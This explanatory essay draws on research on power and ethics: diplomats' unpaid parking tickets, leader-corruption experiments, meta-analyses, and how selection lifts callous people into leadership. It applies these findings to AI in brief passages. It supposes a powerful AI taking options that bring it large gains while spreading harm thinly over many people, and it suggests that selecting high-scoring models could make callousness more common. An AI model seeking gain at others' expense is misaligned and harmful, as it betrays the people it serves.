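Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines because they had legal immunity. Fisman and Miguel's *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007) reports that diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years. The city then began taking away repeat offenders' diplomatic number plates, and violations fell by about 98%. Before that, diplomats tended to break the rules more often the longer they stayed. The increase was largest among those from countries with little corruption, so some good habits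 seem to have weakened when breaking the rules had no consequences.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss students real power over one another's pay. The researchers randomly chose 162 leaders, who could leave the payments alone, give up a little to make them more equal, or take 50 extra points at a total cost of 60 to their followers. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some had a fourth option, to take 150 points at a total cost of 180. The estimated chance that a leader would choose a harmful option was 39% with one follower and three options, and 78% with three followers and four options.

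In a second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% named the harmful option. Among the leaders who had rejected it, 19% of the more powerful ones never chose a harmful option after receiving their extra power, compared with 47% of the low-power leaders over the same period. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer harmful choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. This is discouraging because a closely related trait most reliably distinguished extraordinary altruists from other people.

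The leaders' sense of power may not explain these results. Three followers split the loss that one follower would have borne alone, so each lost less, and the fourth option tripled the leader's gain. But a powerful AI could also have options that bring it large gains and spread the harm thinly over many people, so the experiment is relevant even if feeling powerful had no effect.

Larger reviews have found more mixed results. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 813 samples with 269,534 people and found that power is associated with less inhibited behaviour. This includes helping as well as aggression, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). In that article, the lead researcher, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever tendencies people already have. Zhang and Wei (2023) found that power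 is associated with more unethical behaviour, and status with less.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined experiments in which 14,871 people briefly felt powerful or powerless. Power had no significant overall effect on helping others. But it increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the help, and reduced helping by 0.37 when they could not. The reduction could be due to chance, and only 23 of the 106 results specified whether anyone could see. Still, the contrast is a reason not to judge how powerful people will behave in private from how they behave in public.

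### Who gets power

People who seek power are more likely to get it, and they may not be typical. Suppose 1% of a million people are callous, and 30% of the callous people want to run a large organisation, compared with 10% of the others. At each of three promotions, 30% of the callous candidates succeed, compared with 20% of the others.

| Stage | Callous people | Others | Share who are callous |
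|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1.0% |
| Want the top job | 3,000 | 99,000 | 2.9% |
| After first promotion | 900 | 19,800 | 4.3% |
| After second promotion | 270 | 3,960 | 6.4% |
| After third promotion | 81 | 792 | 9.3% |

Ambition alone nearly triples the share, and three fairly small advantages triple it again. If callous candidates succeeded 22% of the time instead of 30%, the final share would be 3.9%. If careful interviewers promoted callous candidates only half as often as other candidates, the final share would be 0.4%.

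Psychopathic tendencies appear to give people only a small advantage in becoming leaders. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found a weak link overall and almost none among women. They concluded that concern about psychopathic bosses may be overblown. However, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they warned that organisations are failing to screen out men with these tendencies. A weak advantage could still matter if it recurred at every promotion, though their results don't show that it does.

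Some evidence also links ambition to narcissism. *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* reports that, in a nationally representative American study, narcissistic people were more likely than others to run for political office. *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are no more effective in the role, and that their extraversion can explain why they rise. Selecting for an outgoing manner can therefore also bring in unwanted traits.

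Developers who train many models and keep the ones with the highest scores could have the same problem. If callous models score even slightly higher, repeated selection will make callousness more common, even though the developers don't intend it.

### Errors to avoid

A trait such as callousness can be heritable without being fixed, though people often mistakenly treat heritable traits as fixed. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited condition that causes severe intellectual disability in children who eat a normal diet, but a special diet started soon after birth largely prevents the disability.

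It is also a mistake to infer good values from good behaviour, which may only reflect the threat of a penalty. In 2003, UN diplomats in New York parked legally almost all the time. Many of the same diplomats had been blocking driveways a year earlier, when they could still park illegally without losing their number plates.

Notorious cases are a poor guide to what is typical. On a University of Chicago podcast, Larsen described how films and television have distorted the public's idea of a psychopath. In 2016, news outlets in several countries covered research suggesting that as many as one in five corporate executives had psychopathic traits. The journal later withdrew the paper after its senior author admitted accidentally paraphrasing another student's dissertation (Retraction Watch, 2018). The retraction was over wording, not data, so it doesn't show that the figure was wrong. But Sanz-García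 and colleagues give a confidence interval of 3% to 25% for the prevalence of psychopathy in the organisations studied, so the true figure could just as well be one in thirty.

Finally, differences between people are partly systematic. Before New York started enforcing its parking rules against diplomats, Egypt's diplomats averaged about 141 unpaid tickets each per year, while Canada's had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more. The raw correlation was weak, at about 0.18, but the link remained after Fisman and Miguel controlled for income and region. An analyst who looked only at the average diplomat would have missed this link. Similarly, a developer who blames a bad training run on chance could miss a cause they might be able to change.
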